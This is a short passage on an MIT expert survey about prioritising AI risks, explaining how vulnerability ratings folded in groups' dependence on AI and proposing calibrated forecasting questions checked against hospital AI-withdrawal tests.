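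The experts did consider dependence indirectly when they rated how vulnerable different groups were. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, these ratings took into account how far each group's operations interact with or depend on AI. The experts judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable, but did not estimate dependence separately.

Repeating the survey would track expert opinion, which could change after a widely reported accident even if dependence stayed the same. A future panel could instead answer checkable questions, such as how many hospitals could still assess 12 patients an hour after a week without AI. Organisers could compare the answers with results from withdrawal tests at a random sample of hospitals, then give more weight to the most accurate experts when asking about untested sectors.
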